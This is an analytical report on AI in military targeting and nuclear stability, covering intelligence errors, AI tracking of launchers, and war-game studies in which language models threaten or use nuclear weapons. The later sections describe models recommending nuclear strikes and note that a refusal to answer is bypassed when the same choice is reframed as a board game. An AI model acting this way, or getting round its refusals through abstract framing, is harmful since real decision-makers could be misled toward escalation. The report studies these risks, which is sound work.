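Analysts do not pick ships at random, so there may have been good reason to suspect this one before anyone asked the chatbot. If the chance of guilt was already 1 in 20, a flag would raise it to about 70%. It is not clear what drew the analyst's attention to the ship, but the 70% figure holds only if the earlier suspicion rested on separate evidence. If it came from the same manifest, the analyst would be counting that evidence twice.

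Even with a better model, most alarms can be false. The Maritime Executive notes that recent models make up results less often than older chatbots but still make mistakes. If a new model cut false alarms tenfold, from 2% of innocent ships to 0.2%, only about 18% of the ships flagged in the original example would actually be guilty.

A 2% or 18% chance that a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon is a good reason to look again by inexpensive and discreet means, but a poor reason for an armed boarding. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, drew a similar lesson in an article and called for the old intelligence practice of checking information against several sources. The arithmetic also shows that those sources must not share an origin.

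### The Minab school strike

A much deadlier case of bad intelligence came on the first day of the same war, when an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, which summarises other outlets' coverage, puts the toll at about 175 to 180.

The best-supported explanation is outdated data. People with knowledge of the preliminary findings told CNN, according to Air Force Times, that Central Command had based the target coordinates on Defense Intelligence Agency intelligence that nobody had updated to show the school. Particle.news reports that the agency's database still listed the building as a military site. According to the headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military also missed a note identifying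 one target as a school. If so, somebody had recorded the correct information, but it did not reach the people who approved the strike.

Maven's role is much less certain. Particle.news quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets. Cooper insisted that humans had approved the strike on the school. This does not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target or ranked it above others. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blame human error. A central question in the inquiries was whether a person had checked the target, and Air Force Times reported that those asking it were still waiting for an official explanation.

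Blaming only humans is a bit too simple, though. People are responsible for keeping a database current, but an old entry becomes more dangerous when software helps a command work through a thousand targets in a day, because each one is likely to get less attention. There may also have been too few people to check the targets. The Decoder reports that Shanahan told the *Los Angeles Times* there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

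In the ship case, the chatbot may have drawn a false conclusion from sound data, whereas at Minab the data itself seems to have been wrong. This difference affects how much the later repairs to Maven can achieve. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that Palantir upgraded the system to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

The upgrade is a sensible answer to old data, but it might not catch a false inference from current data, and the analyst's chatbot may have had no connection to Maven. The upgrade is also only as good as the records it consults. Comparing a target with newer satellite images is close to an independent check, but rereading the same database entry is no more independent than the second report on the ship.

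### Would people catch the next one?

Two replies to all this deserve a serious answer: intelligence was bad long before AI, and in the ship case people caught the error.

A similar intelligence error occurred without AI in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. The dispute damaged relations between Washington and Beijing but did not lead to fighting, which is a reason for caution about the claim that the 2026 error "almost started a war". The 2026 incident was more dangerous in one respect, because armed Americans were about to board a ship in a region at war, whereas the 1993 inspection took place in port and with China's agreement. Even so, a boarding would have been several steps from nuclear use. China would have had to respond with force, and both governments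 would have had to refuse to back down until the fighting crossed a nuclear threshold.

With AI, a weak claim can reach a commander in convincing form faster and more often. ynet's *ה-AI טעה בזיהוי* (2026), an Israeli account of the CNN story, quotes the remark that AI lets you get to a bad idea faster. An analyst who had to find the intercepts, read them and write the report had several chances to notice that the evidence was thin, but one using a chatbot may have only one chance. Senior officers do not get correspondingly more time to read and question reports.

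The second reply is also true, but one successful check does not show how often such checks succeed, and nobody caught the error at Minab in time. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that comparable mistakes had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching AI errors when it identifies and selects targets. Errors that nobody catches are less likely to become news stories about AI, so the public cases do not reveal the failure rate.

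The would-be boarders also had an unusually good chance of catching a mistake. A cargo ship is slow, a boarding takes time to prepare, and a claim about nuclear weapons components is alarming enough that senior people want to see the evidence. A false report that an adversary is dispersing its missiles would look far more routine and might go into a leader's briefing unchecked.

Time is only part of the explanation, as Stanislav Petrov's false alarm of September 1983 shows. The computers at his Soviet warning centre reported one American missile launch and then several more. He had only minutes to judge the reports, but he had reasons to doubt them. The satellite warning system was new and he did not fully trust it, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and a handful of missiles seemed an unlikely way to start a nuclear war.

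Petrov knew that a machine had raised the alarm, which machine it was, and what a separate sensor showed. Someone who reads a finished intelligence report may know none of this. The commanders in 2026 had more time than Petrov, but they had to find out that a chatbot was behind the report before they could doubt it for the same reasons he doubted the alarm.

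## Can AI-assisted conventional strikes threaten nuclear forces?

Fear of losing its nuclear weapons in a fast conventional war could provoke a government into using them, even if the AI makes no mistakes. Conventional drones have already destroyed Russian strategic bombers, so some nuclear forces are vulnerable to conventional attack. Destroying enough weapons to prevent retaliation is much harder, and probably no state could do it to Russia or the United States. But a government that fears such an attack may act before any state can carry one out.

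### How a conventional attack can look like a nuclear one

The main argument about this danger predates the large-scale use of AI in war. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, pointed out that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly reach the satellites, radars and communication links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, even when these systems are far from the fighting. An attacker may have ordinary military reasons to strike them, but the victim may not believe it. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, explain how such strikes could lead to nuclear use.

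In a war with Russia, for example, the United States might bomb Russian early-warning radars because they also track objects in space and could help Russia attack American satellites. Russia might think the Americans were blinding it before an attack on its nuclear forces. It could then send mobile missiles out of their garrisons, put bombers on alert and issue nuclear threats. In an extreme case, it might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. Acton and his co-authors call this crisis instability. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but if it dispersed its missiles as a precaution, the United States might think China was about to fire them.

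American fears could also start the escalation. In Acton's scenario of a Russian attack on early-warning satellites, Washington wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is coming. American nuclear strategy also includes damage limitation, which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be fired and intercepting the rest. This takes very good sensors, especially against mobile missiles. Acton and colleagues warn that if a conventional war was degrading those sensors, Washington might feel it had to act before it lost the chance, even if it did not expect a nuclear attack.

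A conventional campaign can hit nuclear forces or their command systems without AI, but AI makes this more likely. An air force that strikes a thousand targets a day will reach the enemy's radars and command posts sooner, and its planners will have less time to check whether each one also serves nuclear forces. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the American strikes on its command system in 2026 could not have hit nuclear command by accident. A similar campaign against China might, because some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades.

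Chinese and Russian experts generally do not regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. They may be right that leaders in a conventional war would recognise a conventional attack as conventional. Acton and his co-authors think this confidence increases the risk, because leaders who do not expect misunderstandings take fewer precautions against them and are more likely to assume the worst about an ambiguous event.

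### Finding a mobile launcher

Many land-based nuclear missiles travel on large trucks, and they survive because an enemy does not know where the trucks are. Armed forces have a poor record of finding mobile launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition diverted hundreds of sorties to hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers, with little success, according to Breaking Defense.

Those Scuds carried conventional warheads, and armies still have good reasons to get better at hunting conventionally armed mobile missiles. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the hunt as a way for the United States, China and Russia to learn to combine AI, cyber operations and data analysis. The Americans also worry about their own launchers, and *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats it as an open question whether US Army and Marine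 Corps missile launchers could survive against Chinese forces. Governments would therefore probably develop the tools to track nuclear missiles even if none of them set out to do so.

*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of these tools. Satellite cameras can see the ground only about 30% of the time because of darkness and cloud, but radar satellites work at night and in any weather. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build. The Finnish company ICEYE now makes small ones for $5–10 million each. Each small satellite surveys far less ground, but hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. They would produce far more images than people could examine, so machine learning would be needed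 to analyse them.

Speed matters because the area a moving launcher could be in grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that then drives off at 40 km/h in an unknown direction. After two hours it could be anywhere within 80 km, a circle of about 20,000 square kilometres. If software picks the launcher out of the image and a weapon arrives within ten minutes of the photograph, the launcher can have gone only 6.7 km, and the circle covers about 140 square kilometres, a 144th of the earlier area.

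A smaller area also means fewer false alarms. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software which mistakes just 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. If those vehicles were spread evenly over the larger circle, the smaller circle would contain less than one false target on average.

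However, the ten minutes must cover all the time from the last sighting to the explosion, including the weapon's flight. A long-range ballistic missile flies for 20 to 40 minutes, and a cruise missile may need hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. In half an hour, the circle in which the launcher could be grows to about 1,260 square kilometres. An attacker with nuclear weapons could bombard the whole area, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads if the launcher were confined to one road, and several dozen if it could use other roads or drive off-road.

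A conventional warhead destroys a much smaller area than a nuclear one, so it has to land very close to the launcher. Some conventional weapons can receive a new target position in flight, which American nuclear missiles cannot do for fear that an enemy might tamper with the signal. A drone already nearby is better still, because it can search the last few kilometres with its own camera and vision software.

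The circle is a crude model of real terrain. A heavy missile truck cannot cross rivers, forests or soft ground at 40 km/h, so the area to search may be much smaller. But the truck can hide in a tunnel or a shed, where a faster search does not help. The calculation also assumes a correct initial sighting, which may be the hardest part.

An enemy can also try to keep its launchers from being spotted. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile launcher that looked like an ordinary semi-trailer truck. Fetter and Sankaran think that even the best satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary trucks on Soviet roads. A modern army could add cheap radio transmitters that imitate a launcher's signals, or small visual changes designed to cause errors in a vision model.

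Models can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental program that had been trained to recognise a missile seen at an angle, giving it data on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but estimated its own success rate at 90%. Vision models have improved a great deal since then, but better models do not completely solve the problem, because a careful enemy will hide its best tricks in peacetime and leave nothing to train on. In 1991 American engineers had to modify the Patriot missile defence software 11 times before it could cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight, but an attack on nuclear forces has to work the first time.

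### Destroying every launcher

Suppose a state has 50 launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. On average, five launchers survive, and each may carry a missile that can destroy a city. If the chance per launcher rises to 99%, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 60%. To raise that to 90%, the attacker would need a 99.8% chance of destroying each launcher.

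| Launchers | Chance of destroying all at 90% each | At 99% each | At 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 60% | 95% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 5% | 74% |

Even a 90% success rate is hard to achieve, because the attacker has to detect each launcher, identify it, get a weapon there in time and destroy it. If each of these four steps works 97% of the time, the attacker destroys only about 89% of the launchers.

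The assumption of independence matters a lot. In practice misses would tend to come together, since a decoy that fools the software in one valley will probably fool it in the next. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that the enemy is unprepared and the attacker destroys each launcher with 99.9% probability. In the remaining one in ten cases, the enemy has a new decoy that cuts this probability to 10%. The average is still about 91% per launcher, but the chance of destroying all 50 is now about 86%. There is also a one in ten chance that about 45 launchers survive, and the attacker may not know about the decoy until after the strike.

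A 60% chance of destroying all of an enemy's nuclear launchers should not tempt a sane attacker, because it leaves a 40% chance of nuclear retaliation. But the state that owns the launchers would probably find a 60% chance of losing them all terrifying, and it may disperse them early, let junior officers decide when to fire, or fire first. AI tracking could therefore provoke dangerous reactions well before it was good enough to disarm anyone. Sethi warns in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that even an exaggerated belief in an AI advantage could push states into riskier nuclear postures.

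### Acting before launch

Military planners call operations against a missile before it takes off "left of launch", because they happen to the left of the launch on a timeline. An attacker can bomb the launcher, jam its communications or break into its computers. A missile on the ground is slower and more vulnerable than one in flight, so attacking it there is attractive if the attacker can tell in time that a launch is coming.

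AI is supposed to provide that warning. Fetter and Sankaran describe an American research effort to train algorithms on satellite images and other data to detect signs of a coming nuclear launch by North Korea or another adversary. Space4Peace's *Countering missile threats ‘left of launch’* quotes an American official, Sandhoo, who expects AI, language models, human intelligence and physics models to be used together on such data. Erich Hernandez-Baquero of the defence company Raytheon expects cyberspace to be the main area of conflict before a launch.

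Launch preparations look much like an exercise, a precaution or the preparation of a conventional missile, so a false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear power that had no intention of firing. Accurate warning also carries a risk. Fetter and Sankaran note that an attacker who can see forces getting ready to leave their bases may be tempted to strike before they disperse. Mobile forces normally protect themselves by dispersing, and this temptation would make dispersal the most dangerous moment of a crisis.

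Cyber operations are even easier to misread, because code that only collects intelligence can look like code meant to disable a missile. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. It is hard to know whether North Korea would follow through, but the law makes a left-of-launch operation against that system very risky. Sethi is among those who want states to ban such cyberattacks.

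### Tracking submarines

Missile submarines are much harder to find than trucks. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. Even with a sensor that could detect a submarine 5 km away, which is very optimistic, Fetter and Sankaran calculate that scanning this area once a day would take 10,000 drones in constant flight. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater.

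The latest work supports this view. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined AI, quantum sensors, sensors in space and advanced acoustics, and found that the only application that would improve detection was using AI to process signals from passive sonar, which listens for a submarine without sending out sound. Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. AI is hard to forecast that far ahead, but part of the obstacle is physical, since even an excellent algorithm can extract only so much from a faint sound in a noisy ocean.

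Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect than American ones, and they have to sail past American allies to reach the open ocean. The Strategist's *China’s deep difficulty* (2025) argues that China's submarines are not close to matching American ones in quietness and reliability. China and Russia therefore keep their missile submarines fairly near home, in waters that they defend with aircraft, ships and attack submarines. Stefanick expects better sensors and undersea drones to help these defenders more than the forces hunting the submarines, because equipment is easier to install and maintain near one's own coast.

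However, American forces might enter the defended waters during a conventional war to sink Chinese attack submarines, and China could not reliably tell whether they were also after its missile submarines. Acton and his co-authors expect uncrewed vehicles to make this problem worse, because a navy may use them more aggressively when no crew is in danger. AI that lets such a vehicle operate alone could therefore raise the risk even if the vehicle never finds a missile submarine.

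### Ukraine's attacks on Russian nuclear forces

Ukraine's war with Russia is the best evidence of how a nuclear power responds when conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar stations, at Armavir in the south and near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Satellite photographs showed damage at Armavir, but the effect at Orsk is less clear. These radars help warn Russia of a nuclear attack, and American officials worried that Moscow would see the strikes as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. SIPRI includes an early-warning radar among the targets of Ukraine's AI-enabled drones but does not explain what the AI did in that attack.

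On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russia's bomber bases in Operation Spider's Web. Its agents had smuggled small drones into Russia inside wooden cabins on trucks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *First satellite images show destroyed Russian bombers after Ukrainian drone strike*, and launched them by remote control. The SBU used over 100 drones, according to The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025), and some hit aircraft more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The SBU targeted five bases, but Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the strike on one, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

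AI had a supporting role. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* explains that human operators flew the drones, and that a drone that lost its signal switched to a planned route and AI algorithms. The warhead then went off automatically at the target. This made the drones harder to stop by jamming, but the operation did not need AI to find the bombers, which were parked in the open at known airfields.

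The damage was serious but smaller than Ukraine first claimed. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* reports 41 aircraft hit, most of them beyond repair. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and 10 or 11 destroyed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counts 15 destroyed in satellite images and up to 23 hit in drone footage, most of them strategic bombers. CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos* (2025) notes that some intact aircraft had unusual objects on top. Russian crews had earlier put tyres on parked bombers, apparently to confuse weapons that recognise an aircraft by its shape.

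Russia responded with conventional weapons. Its defence ministry played down the losses, and peace talks with Ukraine went ahead in Istanbul the next day. Later that week Russia fired large numbers of missiles and drones at Kyiv and other cities and called this retaliation.

By then Russia had a nuclear doctrine that seemed to cover such attacks. The version that President Putin approved in November 2024, six months after the radar strikes, puts more emphasis on "aerospace attacks" as grounds for nuclear use and names drones alongside aircraft and missiles. That wording refers to a massive attack that crosses Russia's border, so it may not apply to Spider's Web, whose drones took off inside Russia. But another clause, already in the 2020 version, covers attacks on sites that Russia needs for nuclear retaliation, and both the radars and the bomber bases arguably qualify. The doctrine only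 describes when Russia may use nuclear weapons, so it did not oblige Putin to do anything. It does not mention AI, and SIPRI connects the new wording with the growing number of Ukrainian drones over Russia, however they are guided.

These events are good evidence that a strike on nuclear forces does not always lead quickly to nuclear use. Russia had a stated justification for using nuclear weapons and a strong motive to restore its reputation, but it did not use them. However, the conditions favoured restraint. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a nuclear attack to follow. Ukraine also could not come close to disarming Russia without destroying its land-based missiles and submarines, which were untouched. American strikes on the same bases during a war between Russia and NATO would look much more like the start of a disarming attack.

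### Large arsenals and small ones

Charles Glaser, a political scientist at MIT, organised a set of studies in response to research suggesting that damage limitation was becoming more feasible. Glaser (2025), *The end of MAD?*, introduces the studies and concludes that American prospects for limiting damage are instead "poor and declining". MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The studies covered mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, and an attacker would have to succeed against nearly all of them at once.

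Estimates of how many warheads would survive a first strike support Glaser's case. In 2019, Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* estimated that an American nuclear first strike would leave Russia with at least 450 warheads and perhaps as many as 1,240. It estimated that a Russian nuclear first strike would leave the United States with about 990 to 1,500. AI would have to make an attack far more effective to leave either country with only a few warheads, and Fetter and Sankaran think a determined, technologically advanced state can offset such improvements with camouflage and deception.

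By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could eventually allow one great power to disarm another. The most feasible approach would be a surprise attack in peacetime, when most weapons are in known places and mobile launchers are still in their garrisons. The attacker would then not have to find moving launchers, the task for which the sceptics' evidence is strongest. But it would also need far better missile defences, and some submarines would still be at sea. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects AI to be able to automate much of the necessary software and design work in the mid-2030s. Even if that happens sooner, the attacker would still have to build and deploy the interceptors and sensors, preferably without being detected.

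Smaller arsenals are easier to destroy completely. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure but thinks that smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. As the table above shows, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher has a 90% chance of destroying all of them if there are only ten.

A small arsenal's vulnerability also depends on which country is trying to find it. North Korea faces the greatest threat, since its adversaries are the United States and South Korea, whose "Kill Chain" strategy openly plans conventional strikes on North Korean missiles before launch. Its mountains and many tunnels help it hide missiles, since satellites cannot see inside them. Pakistan is within easy reach of Indian missiles, but India has far fewer satellites than the United States and would find it much harder to track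 every launcher. In May 2025, Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A ceasefire followed within a day, and no public evidence suggests that AI chose the target or that India was trying to disarm Pakistan.

India usually stores its warheads away from its launchers in peacetime. This slows any launch, which gives leaders time to discover a mistake. But an enemy with good surveillance could watch the warheads leave storage and strike before they reached the launchers. If India worried about this, it might keep its weapons ready to fire and give up that extra time.

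### China's build-up

China may already have reacted to this kind of pressure. It had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2019. SIPRI thinks one reason is probably China's concern that its deterrent might not survive America's advanced conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous.

This concern dates back to at least 2007. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007), by a Chinese arms control specialist, studied whether a proposed American system of radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 launchers. It concluded that simple countermeasures could probably defeat the tracking, but that the launchers might still not survive an attack by the huge American nuclear arsenal. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018), some Chinese strategists agreed with Western scholars that an American first strike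 might destroy all of China's nuclear forces.

Others see China's build-up mainly as a threat. *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (Kroenig and Rosenstein, 2026) calls it a nuclear "breakout" and warns that the United States will soon have to deter two rivals with arsenals as large as its own. Both readings could be true, since China may have started building because it felt vulnerable and may still end up with forces it can use to threaten others.

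AI's role is difficult to determine, because Chinese fears of a disarming strike began well before Maven and missile defence is an obvious alternative explanation. National Defense University's *WMD* (2025) warns that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, could put China's and Russia's ability to retaliate at risk and set off an arms race. AI tracking and missile defence make each other more threatening, since a shield that could not stop a full attack might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

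A state can fairly reliably offset better tracking by building more launchers. If an attacker can destroy each mobile launcher with 99% probability, its chance of destroying all of them falls from 60% to 5% when the state expands from 50 launchers to 300. This makes an early, panicked launch less likely, because the state can expect some weapons to survive. But it also means there are more nuclear weapons to guard and more that could be mistaken for conventional ones, and rivals may build more in response.

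## Do AI planning aids make a nuclear choice more likely?

A government that fears losing its nuclear launchers in a conventional war will ask its staff for options, and the staff may turn to the software they have been using to plan the conventional campaign. That software could recommend a nuclear threat or strike. It could also change how much time the leader has to weigh the decision.

Language models often choose nuclear weapons in games whose rules reward escalation. When researchers ask for advice and keep no score, the models hardly ever recommend a nuclear strike, but they recommend nuclear threats fairly often. These experiments test the models alone, so they do not show whether officers would take the advice.

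### The early war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) drew attention to the problem by testing five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, from three opening situations, with ten runs of each. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) explains that in each simulation, one model played eight invented countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases as far as nuclear use. The most aggressive was a raw version of GPT-4, the only one of the five not trained on human ratings of its answers.

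In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a game about a US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted with the details of the scenario. But the game offered no nuclear options, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, so the comparison is evidence about aggression in general rather than nuclear use.

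Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They gave each country an escalation score, which counted some peaceful acts as −2 and a nuclear attack as 60. The average score was 6.37. It fell to 3.33 when they made the model's answers less random by lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.01. When they instead told the model to write down ways to de-escalate before acting, the average fell to 2.76 and the few nuclear attacks disappeared.

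Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is limited evidence for that conclusion, and the simulated countries still escalated to some degree under every setting. Their stronger finding is that an instruction of fewer than 50 words, in a prompt of about 1,800, can change the outcome this much. Other short instructions could presumably make a model more aggressive.

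### Payne's simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Both sides moved at the same time, and an accident occasionally turned a nuclear move into a more extreme one.

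In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear use, which means limited strikes on military targets. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened the enemy's cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves seldom worked as a deterrent, since the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them. Payne told Axios that the models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

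The figure of 20 games may be slightly too high. Payne seems to count every move at or above the rung for a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher rungs are threats. A few of these games may therefore have ended without anyone firing a nuclear weapon.

More importantly, the rules favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A threat against cities counted for much less until one side had used a tactical weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. The models were not given the numbers behind the options, but they received the territorial changes after each turn and could have inferred which choices gained territory. The text of some scenarios also openly encouraged escalation, with a warning in one that allies would defect if the leader backed down and a statement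 in another that success required "decisive nuclear action".

The rules do not fully explain why models cross the nuclear threshold, because GPT-5.2 played a 40-turn game against itself without going beyond nuclear signalling. Still, the games mainly show that these models will cross it in pursuit of a goal if that looks like the way to win. This matters for planning aids because military staff also give their software a goal, such as stopping an offensive.

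Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadline's effect cannot be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario, and some of the deadline games were about an imminent first strike or the survival of the regime. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the model's time to reason. The model was responding to a description of urgency, and a staff officer in a real crisis would probably write a similar one.

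### Advice without a score

Jensen and colleagues' benchmark is the main contrary result. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers gave several versions of each to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked every question five times, collecting 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat and a nuclear attack. No option was treated as correct or earned points.

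Each model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. But the models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers. Jensen and colleagues worry that planning tools that suggest nuclear threats this often could help make them normal. A threat can also provoke the other side to put its forces on alert or prepare to strike first. Nuclear threats are therefore a more realistic concern than nuclear attacks, at least when users ask a planning aid a neutral question.

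The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once would not notice this. Asking repeatedly would reveal it, but would also make the officer more likely to get a nuclear recommendation. If a model recommends a nuclear option in 20% of its runs, an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once.

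The choice of country mattered more than the wording. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since the models often reasoned from each country's known policies. A quarter of the answers for China, for example, mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But if American planners used such a model to play North Korea, it could make them expect a nuclear attack and consider striking first.

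To test wording, the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers by four to eight percentage points for three of the eight models and made no significant difference for the other five. Wording had a much weaker effect here than deadlines seemed to have in Payne's games.

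All these results come from a menu of five options, two of them nuclear. In a small extra test, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above", and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. They usually proposed combining options or attaching conditions, such as backing diplomacy with pressure. Across all the topics in the benchmark, only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed had a nuclear element. A fixed menu excludes some of the more careful answers. But military staffs also present leaders with a short list of options, and a nuclear planning staff would put nuclear options on it.

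### The same model with a different question

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested the opposite extreme, a scenario in which a nuclear strike was always the winning move. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country against one that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. Each model made a single decision after nine scripted rounds of escalation. Touchent varied how well the country was doing and the language of the prompt, with 30 runs for each combination.

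GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition, even when its side was already winning. Models from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek behaved similarly. Claude Opus 4.6 was more selective. In the English runs, it launched 90% of the time when its side was losing and never when its side was level or ahead.

Language had a large effect on some models. When its side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, telling it to write out its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese text links nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but this is hard to verify without access to the training data. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

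All three of these recent experiments included GPT-5.2. It nearly always launched in Touchent's experiment, hardly ever recommended a nuclear attack in Jensen and colleagues' experiment, and used tactical nuclear weapons in one of Payne's six open-ended games. A score for "nuclear restraint" that ignores how the user frames the question would therefore mean very little.

Refusals are also a weak safeguard. Several of the nine models declined to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice appeared as a move in a board game. A planning tool may describe a war in similarly abstract terms, such as units, objectives and courses of action, even if no one is trying to get around a refusal.

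The tone of the advice may also mislead a staff. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students in four crisis exercises on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Models and students both chose harsher actions as the crises went on, but the models still justified theirs mostly in terms of stability and cooperation.

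### A player and an adviser

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that people have misread experiments like Payne's. War games exist to study human judgement under pressure, so games between language models show how the models behave rather than how people would. They also find it unsurprising that the models escalate, because much of the classic writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and comparatively little is about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed.

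Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming expert at Stanford, and her team also suspect the training data. According to The Decoder, she told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons, but admitted that nobody really knows why. Training data is a plausible but incomplete explanation. If it simply made models aggressive, Jensen and colleagues should have seen many more recommendations to attack.

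Playing a leader is also a different task from helping officers plan. Payne gave the leaders his models played personalities, and one leader's briefing described him as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. A planning aid has no reputation to defend, and officers can reject its proposals. Jensen and Touchent came closer to real use by casting the model as an adviser, but no human received the advice in their experiments.

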